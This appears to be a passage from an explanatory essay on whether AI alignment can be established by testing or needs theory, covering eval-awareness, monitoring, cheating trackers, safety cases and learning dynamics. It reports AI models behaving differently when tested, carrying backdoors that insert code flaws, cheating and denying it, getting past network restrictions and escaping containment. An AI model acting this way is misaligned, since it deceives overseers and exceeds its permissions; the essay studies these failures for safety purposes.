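A small improvement in a model's ability to recognise tests can therefore cancel the benefit of a large increase in testing. The rarity of the misbehaviour matters as much. If a misaligned model recognises 90 per cent of tests and misbehaves in only one in 10,000 of the others, it takes about 300,000 tests without misbehaviour to shift the odds twentyfold in favour of alignment. Testers don't know either of these rates for a real model, and they have no agreed way to choose the starting odds.

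The calculation doesn't show that test-only models exist, but Evan Hubinger and colleagues deliberately built something close to one in 2024. They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024 (described in Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). Standard safety training did not remove this behavior. The experiment shows that a model can have such a disposition and keep it through later training, but not how often ordinary training produces one.

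### Do current models recognise tests?

Models can often tell a test from real use. Joe Needham and colleagues showed this in 2025 with 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, the best model rated the test as more test-like about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. In the same year, Anthropic reported in the system card (safety report) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model said it suspected a test in about 13 per cent of transcripts from an automated audit. Neither figure can be used directly in the table above, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and may recognise one without behaving any differently.

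Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in similar situations in real use, on long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six behaved worse in the tests, the opposite of what the test-only hypothesis predicts. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for made a large one. Its behaviour improved if the stated purpose was correct and worsened if it was wrong. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

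The tests exaggerated the problem in those six models, which is reassuring about the models but less so about testing. The 0.1 per cent bound assumes that the two rates are the same, and here they differed in a direction that few people expected.

Another model may show the opposite pattern. A forum post by peralice (2026), *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, describes a task designed to tempt models into cheating. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The previous version, Fable 5.1, cheated in 57 per cent of runs without the sentence and 53 per cent with it. The post calls these results "very tentative", and they come from a single task. They may also fit Hsu and Arnesen's findings, because the sentence told the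 model both that it was being tested and what the test measured.

### Reading the model's reasoning

If a model's actions fit several motives, its written reasoning might help show which one is behind them. Leading models write out intermediate steps before they answer or act, and developers often have a second model read those steps. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other available evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

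Written reasoning is most informative if a model cannot do difficult tasks without it. AISI tests this with mathematics problems that the model must answer without writing any working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models could solve only those that would take about 6 minutes. A monitor that reads only the working would have nothing to check in such cases.

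AISI had expected some decline. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews to describe how auditing and monitoring were likely to become less effective without intervention. That December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

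Visible reasoning still has some value. Many agents work for hours, far beyond 40 minutes of a student's effort, and probably still need to write down much of their reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes monitors as a core approach to safety, partly because "Alignment is not solved". But written reasoning is also an output of the model, so a developer who relies on it has to assume that it reflects the computation that produced the action. That assumption becomes riskier as models need to write less.

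### Better tests and data from real use

Developers who rely on experiments know about these problems and respond to them in several ways. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests for known risks with monitoring during training and use, simulations of deployment, and audits in which testers search for failures.

More varied tests reduce the share of real uses that no test resembles. More realistic tests also reduce the share that a model recognises as tests. In the table, cutting recognition from 99 to 90 per cent makes each clean test provide ten times as much evidence. Developers can build realistic tests from past conversations by having a new model write the next reply. This is harder for an agent with access to a bank or a power station, because nobody wants to give an untested model the real controls. Testers then have to assume that the model will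 behave the same way when the consequences are real.

Audits are good at finding failures because auditors examine the most suspicious cases rather than a random sample. For the same reason, an audit that finds nothing can't be used to estimate how often the model fails. Its value depends on whether the auditors would have found a problem if there had been one. Developers can check this by planting faults in a model and seeing whether auditors find them, but they have to assume that natural faults are no harder to find than planted ones.

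Data from real use avoid the artificial setting of a test. People would soon notice a test-only model that misbehaved in a tenth of unrecognised cases, even if it had passed every test before release. But such data contain only the failures that somebody notices. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved both exceeding their task and deception. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 public complaints from users, labelled "Reports, not verified events". An automatic classifier rated about 41 per cent of them as harmless and 3.4 per cent as severe. Neither collection records how often agents behaved well, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them. People are also more likely to report a deleted folder than a subtly wrong analysis.

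A developer can estimate how often a model fails by monitoring a random sample of real uses. The estimate will hold in future only if people keep using the model in similar ways and the model stays the same. Barez and colleagues point out that if developers update a model after release, the test results describe an earlier version. Monitoring real use also means some failures affect people before the developer learns of them, which is tolerable only if someone can correct the mistakes later.

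### Cheating rates across models

Developers can also look for trends across many models. Gray Swan, a security startup, began publishing such data in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures, among other things, how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, calculated as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and each variant runs five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. In one run, an agent that had to free up space on a shared system deleted a file another team was still using.

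| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The rates vary widely between models, and Claude's fell by more than two-thirds between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. Developers can evidently reduce this kind of misbehaviour without a theory of where it comes from. The tracker also lets outsiders compare models without relying on developers' own reports. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to some of those developers, but it pays for the public tests itself under a conflict-of-interest policy.

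The exact figures are much less certain than the range. The 95 per cent interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. With 25 scenarios, a model that always cheated in one and never in the others would score 4 per cent, and a model that cheated in a fifth of the runs of a single scenario would score 0.8 per cent. If a model either always or never cheats in a given scenario, even a score of zero across all 25 is compatible with cheating in up to 11 per cent of similar scenarios.

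Results also depend heavily on which scenarios the testers choose. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tied on Gray Swan's test, but on an unfinished benchmark that peralice describes, Fable cheated about 10 per cent of the time and Opus about 30 per cent. In July 2026, AISI tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Most did not admit it when asked. AISI tested earlier models on different tasks, so its results don't contradict Gray Swan's, but a buyer who saw only one of the tests could easily have been misled.

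The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, states the assumption that makes such a tracker relevant to alignment. It has some support from MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment, in which a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks also became more likely to sabotage safety work. This is evidence that a high cheating rate is a bad sign, but a low rate is a good sign about high-stakes behaviour only if models are also unlikely to behave well on small tasks and badly on large ones. The tracker can't test that, because all its tasks are small. Training against cheating might also stop it in familiar tasks without removing its cause.

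### The argument for going beyond evaluation

All of these replies assume something about how a model's behaviour in tested cases relates to its behaviour in untested ones. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue that more testing cannot justify that assumption. Many settings of a network's weights reach an equally low loss on the training data, and some of them use quite different internal algorithms. Networks that behave alike on the training data may therefore behave differently on other inputs. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues conclude that, because people will use general-purpose AI in new situations, its developers need to understand how data shape a network's internal structure and how that structure determines its behaviour on new inputs.

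Thomas McCoy and colleagues had already demonstrated the problem by training 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in random details of training, and all of them scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on ordinary test questions. The researchers then asked the copies whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor", along with other questions of that form. Accuracy on these questions ranged from 0 to 66 per cent, and nobody could have told the best copy from the worst by their ordinary scores.

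Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that training may be biased towards bad solutions, in reply to the objection that these don't matter if training hardly ever finds them. Human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, so a shortcut that satisfies most of the training examples may be much simpler than the rule developers intended. The researchers use singular learning theory, a mathematical account of learning in models such as neural networks, to show that learning can favour a simpler but less accurate solution when data are limited. This could happen even if unlimited data would specify the right behaviour perfectly. However, the result comes from an idealised kind of learning, and developers might catch the simple solution in it by its slightly higher loss.

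The BERT experiment also supports the other side, because a test revealed the difference between the copies. But McCoy and colleagues came up with the doctor and lawyer example by guessing at the mechanism, not by sampling more ordinary sentences. They suspected that such models judge by whether two sentences share the same words, and wrote questions on which that shortcut would fail. They made this guess without a theory of the network and without looking inside it.

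So the argument shows that testers need some idea of what a model might be doing, which is less than the deep understanding that Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues call necessary. How much less depends on how well people can guess what to test for. A shared-word shortcut is easy to imagine, but emergent misalignment surprised safety researchers, who would have had little reason to test for it. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues concede that the understanding needed for safety may be out of reach.

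## Can engineers make something safe before they can explain it?

If that understanding is out of reach, or arrives too late, developers will have to stop or find a way to make AI safe without it. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks they should stop. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), he argues that AI used to be a science, because its early researchers were trying to develop a working theory of cognition. They failed, and most of their successors gave up and trained bigger networks. Soares considers the prospects of aligning an AI smarter than people "quite dim" without a science of artificial minds. Most developers have carried on, and the history of engineering gives them some support.

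### Soares's three obstacles

The first obstacle is that a science of AI would probably make AI more capable before making it safe. Soares expects that anyone who could see exactly how a language model works would find a mess of hacks and coincidences. Researchers who untangled it well enough to control the system's goals would also see where it is inefficient, and he guesses that they would find the inefficiencies first. This is a problem for anyone who wants to explain AI before scaling it, because the explanation might speed up the scaling.

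People who disagree with Soares about what to do also see alignment as entangled with the rest of AI research. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that concrete progress on alignment has generally been intertwined with progress on AI as a whole. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback makes models behave more as people want, and was also key to building the first AI assistants. Jesse Hoogland, who studies singular learning theory, goes further in his 2025 talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, saying that every alignment technique in practical use is an ordinary training technique with different data.

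The second obstacle is that nobody can reliably tell a real solution from a fake one. Soares imagines a world in which several research teams have competing theories of how AI systems think and have used them to predict odd failures. Officials could then follow the scientific consensus when deciding who may build a more powerful system. He expects officials will instead hear one company point out how rarely its AI says bad words, another report that its AI can't yet deceive people, and a third promise to have AI systems supervise one another. Officials would have no good way to choose, and the companies that want to go ahead have money and status.

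The third obstacle is that some part of the design must work on the first critical try. Suppose a country is considering making Bob its dictator and lets him run his town as dictator first. Bob may behave well there because the townspeople can still beat him up or deny him the job, so his good behavior is poor evidence about what he will do once he commands the army. Likewise, an AI that could take power over the world would have an option it never really had in the laboratory. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) calls situations where going rogue is a real option "dangerous inputs". The difficulty is that developers have to train and test on safe inputs.

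A theory of cognition could help by showing which laboratory situations would put the AI in the same state of mind as the real situation. But the theory would itself be untested in the real situation. Soares compares it to Newtonian mechanics, which made excellent predictions for two centuries but would fail for a payload sent to a distant planet at close to the speed of light. His example also shows the limits of the explanatory theory he is asking for, since Newton had one and it would not have been enough. Soares's partial answer is to keep the first critical task as modest as possible, much as Newtonian mechanics is accurate enough to put a satellite into orbit.

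Soares and MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, made the first-try argument in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare the problem to launching a space probe that nobody can reach to repair. Soares does not expect the theory to arrive in time. He recommends that people stop building more powerful AI and look for another route to a good future, such as running human minds on computers.

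### The case for experiment

Supporters of experiment reply that hardly any field has advanced far by reasoning alone. If an argument has 20 independent steps, each 95 per cent likely to be right, the chance that they are all right is only 36 per cent (0.95²⁰). Evidence lets people catch a wrong step before they build on it. Fields without much evidence tend to divide into schools that argue for generations, as medicine did for most of its history. General relativity is the usual example of a theory that came mostly from thought, but there are few others.

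Experimenters can't safely study a superintelligent AI, so they propose to produce its likely faults in weaker models and study those. Hubinger and colleagues, for example, trained models to insert security flaws into code only when the prompt gave a certain year. The results are useful only if they carry over to stronger systems. Some findings about neural networks have carried over. In 2013 researchers discovered adversarial examples, inputs with tiny changes that make a network misclassify them, and the problem has persisted through large changes in design and scale. A more striking case comes from biology, where a group in the 1940s chose to study viruses that infect bacteria. Much of what they and their successors learned about genes also holds for people.

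But bacteria and people share ancestors, and those biologists already knew a good deal about the larger organisms they hoped to explain. Nobody has a superintelligent AI to compare with today's models. Even supporters of experiment say that researchers who extend a finding to a new case have to think about what might stop it from holding, which requires some idea of the mechanism.

OpenAI used to imagine that AI would suddenly change from a toy into something that could transform the world. According to a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* (2025), the company now expects a continuous series of increasingly useful systems, with developers learning from each one how to make the next safe. This is the main reply to the first-try argument. If each system is only slightly more powerful than the last, no attempt is entirely new.

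Dividing one big leap in capability into small steps reduces the danger only if the failures along the way are mild enough to survive and teach developers something that makes later steps safer. Otherwise, ten small steps that each carry a 5 per cent risk of an irreversible disaster are about as dangerous as one leap that carries a 40 per cent risk, since 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40 per cent. Even with small steps, there would still be a first step at which an AI could take power, although developers would by then have watched a system almost as capable.

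A reader who replied to Soares's post brought up the Wright brothers, who are sometimes said to have solved steering before they worried about power. The reader pointed out that the brothers kept improving their gliders, found that much of the published aerodynamic data was wrong, and collected their own. They could work this way because their flights were short, low and over sand.

Pachocki agrees with Soares about the present state of knowledge. He calls deep learning "largely an experimental science" and says that OpenAI's large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise the company. He says the field has no satisfactory theory of generalisation and probably won't get one soon without help from more powerful AI. He concludes that the ability to check alignment by experiment is arguably even more important than the alignment techniques themselves. Soares had already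 objected to waiting for help from more powerful AI, arguing that AI systems will be able to speed up AI research long before they can solve alignment.

### What theory-first work has produced

MIRI spent years on agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have goals, reason about itself and act in a world it is part of. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Yudkowsky and two colleagues tried to specify an agent that would let people switch it off. If the agent values being switched off too little, it has a reason to resist, and if it values this too much, it has a reason to get itself switched off. They showed that an agent that values staying on and being switched off equally would have neither reason, but it would also have no reason to keep the switch working.

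*Logical Induction* (2016), also from MIRI, was more successful. It describes a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted, and proves that no efficient betting strategy could make unlimited profits from the method's mistakes without risking unlimited losses. The method is far too slow to use in practice. In 2017, MIRI began a new, mostly private line of research, and at the end of 2020 it reported that this work had largely fallen short of its hopes. In 2024, MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities.

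Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center began in 2021 by asking how to make a model report what it knows when people cannot check the answer. It published its best ideas with counterexamples to them. The centre then looked for "heuristic arguments", explanations of a network's behaviour that are less strict than proofs. In 2024 two of its researchers tried to estimate how often small language models would produce outputs too rare to find by ordinary sampling. Methods that modelled the network's internal activity statistically beat ordinary sampling, but methods that searched for inputs likely to cause the output did better still.

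None of this theory can align a large model, but it did raise questions that experimenters now work on, including whether a model might behave well in training to avoid being changed, as Hubinger and colleagues suggested. Probably no more than a few dozen people have worked on such theory full-time, so their failure to solve alignment is only weak evidence that nobody can solve it this way. It is stronger evidence that no solution will be ready soon.

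### Steam engines and their boilers

The steam engine is the favourite example of a machine that worked before anyone could explain it. Thomas Newcomen built his engine in 1712, and James Watt patented a much more efficient design in 1769. Sadi Carnot worked out the limits on what any heat engine can do in 1824, and physicists established the laws of thermodynamics around 1850. By then, engineers had been improving steam engines for more than a century, mainly by trial and error.

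They also raised the pressure, and boilers began to burst. In 1817 a boiler exploded on a steam packet at Norwich and killed ten people. Hoogland describes how a House of Commons committee investigated and recommended safety valves, pressure tests, and wrought iron instead of cast iron. The United States had many more steamboats and far more deaths. The Commissioner of Patents estimated in 1848 that 233 explosions had killed 2,563 people there since 1816. In 1852 Congress required annual pressure tests, federal inspectors and licensed engineers on passenger steamboats. Explosions on land continued, including one at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, that killed 58 people in 1905. Massachusetts then wrote strict boiler rules, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) followed with a national code, its first edition dated 1914. Over the following decades explosions became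 much rarer, even though pressures kept rising.

Hoogland uses this history to argue that at some point people need theoretical progress to make powerful machines safe. He mentions thermodynamics, the kinetic theory of gases and catastrophe theory, which describes sudden changes in systems under gradually increasing strain. But mathematicians developed catastrophe theory in the 1960s and 1970s, long after boilers had become much safer. Thermodynamics explains how much work an engine can get from heat, which is a different question from when its boiler will burst.

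For that, engineers used a much simpler piece of theory. The stress that tries to split a cylindrical boiler along its length is

stress = pressure × radius / wall thickness

A boiler with a radius of 0.6 metres, walls 1 centimetre thick and steam at 1 megapascal (about ten times atmospheric pressure) has a wall stress of 1 × 0.6 / 0.01 = 60 megapascals. Wrought iron breaks at roughly 300 megapascals, so the boiler has a safety factor of five, the factor the ASME code required. The margin covered rust, bad rivets and other weaknesses that nobody had calculated. In the 1830s the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia had measured the strength of boiler iron at different temperatures, and tested and rejected a popular idea that boilers exploded because hot metal split water into explosive gas.

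Engineers made boilers safe without a full theory of the engine, but they had a modest theory of how boilers fail, as well as measurements, inspections and rules that owners had to obey. AI developers have nothing quite like pressure, a single quantity that they can measure and keep at a fifth of the level that causes failure. The closest thing may be Gao and colleagues' measure of how far a model's answers have moved from what it would normally write, but it covers only one kind of failure.

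### Aspirin

Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, 72 years before John Vane discovered that it blocks the production of prostaglandins, substances involved in pain and fever. By then, doctors had learned from experience what dose worked and who should avoid it. Patients who felt ill could stop taking the drug, and its effects would wear off.

Aspirin had been on sale for about 80 years when American studies linked it to Reye's syndrome around 1980. The syndrome is a rare and often fatal illness of the liver and brain that mainly affects children recovering from flu or chickenpox. Health officials told parents not to give children aspirin for those illnesses, and reported cases in the United States fell from 555 in the worst year to no more than two a year in the mid-1990s. The warning worked even though researchers still have not fully explained how aspirin contributes to the syndrome.

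Knowing the mechanism also led to failures. Chemists used Vane's discovery and later work to design Vioxx, a painkiller meant to spare the stomach by blocking only one of the two enzymes that aspirin blocks. Merck withdrew it in 2004 after a trial showed that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

### When people can afford to learn from failure

Boilers and aspirin became safer through use because most of their failures were local and eventually visible, and everyone else survived them. But chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases that manufacturers began using in refrigerators around 1930, caused damage that was global and took decades to detect. They passed the safety tests that people thought to run because they are neither poisonous nor flammable. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy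 ozone. In 1985 scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

| Failure | How far it reached | When people noticed | What they could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boiler explosion | One ship or building | At once | Inspect other boilers and change the rules |
| Reye's syndrome | One child at a time | About 80 years after aspirin went on sale | Stop giving aspirin to children with flu or chickenpox |
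| Ozone loss from CFCs | The whole planet | First by calculation, after more than 40 years | Ban the gases and wait decades for the ozone to recover |

Scientists used theory to predict that CFCs would deplete ozone, a danger that product testing could not have revealed. The prediction came early enough for governments to agree on limits in 1987. The theory was incomplete, since it predicted a gradual loss and nobody expected the ozone hole.

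Most AI failures so far have resembled boiler explosions and bad drug reactions in that they affected particular users or organisations, and developers could withdraw or retrain the model. However, a fault in a popular model is present in every copy, whereas boilers were built individually and had different defects. An AI system might also behave differently when it is being inspected, which a boiler doesn't. Engineers had 97 years between the Norwich explosion and the ASME code, while AI developers release new models every few months. If an AI could copy itself to computers outside its developers' control, conceal its actions and prevent people from correcting it, its failure would not be local, visible or survivable. Soares's argument is about that kind of system, and the history of boilers offers little reassurance about it.

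### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows how well iteration works with current systems. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published that July, describes how the company gave some staff a model that could work on one problem for a very long time. The model misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's earlier tests had not caught. In one case, staff told it to post its results only on an internal channel, but the benchmark's instructions were to post them publicly. The model spent an hour finding a way past its restrictions and published the results.

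OpenAI withdrew access and turned the incidents into new tests. It found that its models tended to forget instructions during long tasks, and that a model trained to remember them stayed aligned for longer. It also built a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions, since each step can look harmless by itself. When the company recreated some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and it judged the rest to be of low severity. Supporters of iteration would hope for results much like these, and one of the fixes came from partly explaining the failure.

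The same month, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Pachocki notes that the agents followed a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that went against the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until it had more evidence of alignment. OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which used roughly 20 per cent as much computation as the work being monitored. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's response that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. The article added that neither company was stopping.

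Five weeks later OpenAI paused training again. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* describes this as the second pause in three months. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that on 20 September a research model got past its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed. The run continued for about two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. OpenAI decided to abandon that model and start a new run with better alignment training. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a central system that could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

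These failures did limited damage, and OpenAI repaired the faults it found. But a model still got out in September, after the company had spent much of the summer strengthening its containment. Some failures also took time to become known. TechSpot mentions an agent that bypassed restrictions on an Australian government statistics site in June, which the authorities heard about only in September. By then Anthropic had also admitted that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations, so outsiders who relied on Anthropic's assurance about guardrails would have had reason to reconsider. Soares's second obstacle concerns this difficulty in judging companies' claims.

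### What a safety case can rest on

After the September escape, OpenAI proposed that developers write a safety case before continuing any major reinforcement learning run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an organised argument, strong enough to stand up to criticism, that people can use a system in particular conditions without unacceptable risk. Industries in which failures can kill people have long used safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) calls them an "aspirational north star" and says they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

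The guidelines also set out how people should check a case. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, says a case must cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Another team member writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the case, and any senior leader reviewing the case can veto the run.

A developer can argue that a model is unable to cause a disaster, that safeguards would stop it if it tried, or that it would not try. Tests can support the claim of inability, but this argument gets weaker as models become more capable. Engineers can also test safeguards by attacking their own containment and measuring how often it holds. Suppose containment, monitoring and an automatic stop each fail in 1 per cent of dangerous episodes. If the failures are independent, all three will fail together in one episode in a million. But if all three fail for some shared reason in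 one episode in 1,000, the combined rate is about one in 1,000. The assumption of independence is hard to defend when a model searches for weak points. In September two of OpenAI's three layers failed in the same episode.

The claim that a model would not try most needs an explanation, because it concerns behaviour in situations unlike the tests. An aircraft's safety case can rely on a theory of flight and on materials whose strength engineers have measured. Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that once an AI model is powerful enough to do serious harm, nobody knows "even in theory" how to show convincingly that it won't. He expects companies under commercial pressure to produce confusing arguments that auditors approve anyway. Rather than wait for a mature science of risk assessment, he would slow development with simple rules that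 don't depend on assessing risk, such as a ban on using AI models less than six months old for AI research.

In ordinary safety engineering, engineers begin by drawing a boundary between the system, which they are responsible for, and its environment. They then specify the conditions in which the system should be safe. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) argues that even these first steps, when applied to advanced AI, raise unsolved questions that agent foundations researchers study. For example, an agent that can write programs, find new tools and contact other AI systems may, unlike a boiler, change what counts as the system while it works.

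Inspectors and written codes did much to make boilers safer, and AI is beginning to get both. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) reports that progress has outpaced several of the field's risk-management practices, and proposes to work with developers on better ones. AISI is not trying to make these compulsory, but they might later become formal standards. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. These assessors can check whether a sandbox holds or an alarm goes off. When they judge whether a model's good behaviour will last, they have much less to go on than a boiler inspector, who knew what a dangerous crack looked like.

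One requirement in OpenAI's guidelines could improve their position. 卜 reports that after a serious incident, researchers have to look for the root cause by experiment, for example by removing parts of the training and seeing whether the misbehaviour still appears.

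## How much of deep learning can theory now explain?

Removing parts of a model's training can show what caused it to misbehave, but only after it has done so. With a good theory of training, developers could predict the effect beforehand. Simon and colleagues argue that such a theory is beginning to form. Their proposed learning mechanics would treat training much as physicists treat motion, with gradients pushing the weights through the space of possible settings as gravity pulls a ball over hilly ground.

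They require this theory to start from the training procedure itself, make numerical predictions that experiments can refute, be useful to engineers and have clear limits. It would predict averages over many weights and examples rather than follow every weight, much as the gas laws describe the average behavior of molecules. It is meant to get the typical case right, not to guarantee anything about the worst case.

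### Five lines of evidence

Simon and colleagues base their optimism on five kinds of research, each of which has a counterpart in physics.

| Line of evidence | Example in deep learning | Counterpart in physics |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified networks that mathematicians can solve exactly | Deep linear networks | The hydrogen atom |
| Limits in which networks become simpler | Infinitely wide networks | A gas with infinitely many molecules |
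| Simple laws found by measurement | The edge of stability | Kepler's and Boyle's laws |
| Theories of the settings that developers choose | Learning rates that carry over to larger models | The Reynolds number, which predicts when a flow turns turbulent |
| Behaviour shared by very different networks | Similar internal representations | Different materials behaving alike near a critical point |

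A deep linear network has several layers but leaves out the nonlinear steps between them, so it can learn only straight-line relationships. Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed in 2014 that such a network can learn the patterns in its data one at a time, strongest first. If a pattern has strength s and a two-layer network has so far learned an amount a of it, then

rate of change of a = 2a(s − a)

Learning is slow at first because each layer's gradient is multiplied by the other layer's weight, and both weights start small. It then speeds up, and levels off as a approaches s. Suppose a starts at 0.001 for each of two patterns, one of strength 2 and one of strength 1. When the network has learned half of the stronger pattern, it has learned only about 4 per cent of the weaker one. Real networks also tend to learn simple relationships before complicated ones, often in abrupt steps.

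Very wide networks train in one of two ways, depending on how their output is scaled. In "lazy" training, each weight hardly moves, but there are so many weights that the output still changes a lot. In "rich" training, the weights move substantially and the network develops internal features suited to the data. Simon and colleagues repeat an experiment in which a 200-neuron network learns to imitate a three-neuron network. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its neurons' weights grew and lined up with those of the three neurons. When they multiplied it by 30, the weights barely moved, although the loss still fell. Theorists can accurately calculate a lazy network's error on new data, but lazy networks often need far more data than the networks used in practice, because they don't learn features.

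The evidence for shared behaviour is more suggestive than exact. Minyoung Huh and colleagues reported in 2024 that the better a language model is, the more closely its measure of which things are similar matches that of vision models, even though language models were trained on text and vision models on pictures. But the closest match scored only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they left open whether that is a lot.

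### The edge of stability

The best-understood of the measured laws concerns the curvature of the loss. Suppose that along one direction the loss is ½λx², where x is the distance from the lowest point and λ is the curvature. The slope is λx, so one step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes x to

x − ηλx = (1 − ηλ)x

Each step therefore multiplies the error by 1 − ηλ. The error shrinks only if this number lies between −1 and 1, so training is unstable when λ exceeds 2/η.

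With a learning rate of 0.1, the limit is 20. If λ is 19, each step multiplies the error by −0.9. The weight overshoots the lowest point every time but lands slightly closer to it, and after 50 steps the error is about 0.5 per cent of its starting size. If λ is 21, each step multiplies the error by −1.1, and after 50 steps the error is 117 times its starting size.

In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that a network's curvature adapts to the learning rate during training, although the above seems to imply that developers must choose a learning rate small enough for the curvature. They trained networks to classify small photographs, using the whole training set for every step. The sharpness, which is the largest curvature in any direction, rose to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then stayed at or just above that value while the loss continued to fall. When they halved the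 learning rate, the sharpness levelled off at about twice the value.

In a perfect bowl, a weight that had passed the limit would swing more and more widely. A real network has other weights, and the curvature changes as they move. Let y be a direction in which the curvature changes at a rate λ′. The loss now contains the term ½λ(y)x², so gradient descent also moves y towards lower curvature, and a single step changes λ by about

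−½η(λ′)²x²

This correction grows with the square of the swing. As the weight swings more widely, the network moves towards flatter regions until λ falls below 2/η. The swings then die down, and the curvature starts to rise again. Alex Damian and colleagues worked out this explanation in 2022. In 2025 Cohen and colleagues described training as a smooth path with oscillations around it, and their calculated paths closely matched those of real networks.

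This qualifies as an explanatory theory because it predicts where the curvature will settle at an untried learning rate and explains why. It is still incomplete. Nobody can explain quantitatively why the curvature of a realistic network rises. The clean result also applies when every step uses the whole training set, whereas developers of large models use a small batch for each step.

### Settings that carry over from small models

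Developers also must choose a learning rate before their one attempt at training a large model. Copying the rate from a small model may not work, because the best learning rate usually changes with width, the number of neurons in a layer.

The theory of wide networks explains why the best learning rate depends on a network's width. A neuron adds up signals from all the neurons in the previous layer. Before training, its weights are random, so many of the contributions cancel. A training step changes the weights in a coordinated way, so the effects of these changes add up. With the usual optimisers for language models, doubling the width therefore doubles the effect of a step on the neuron's output unless developers halve the learning rate for those weights. If the best rate at a width of 256 is 0.01, a network 32 times as wide needs about 0.0003. Other weights, such as those in the first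 and last layers, follow different rules.

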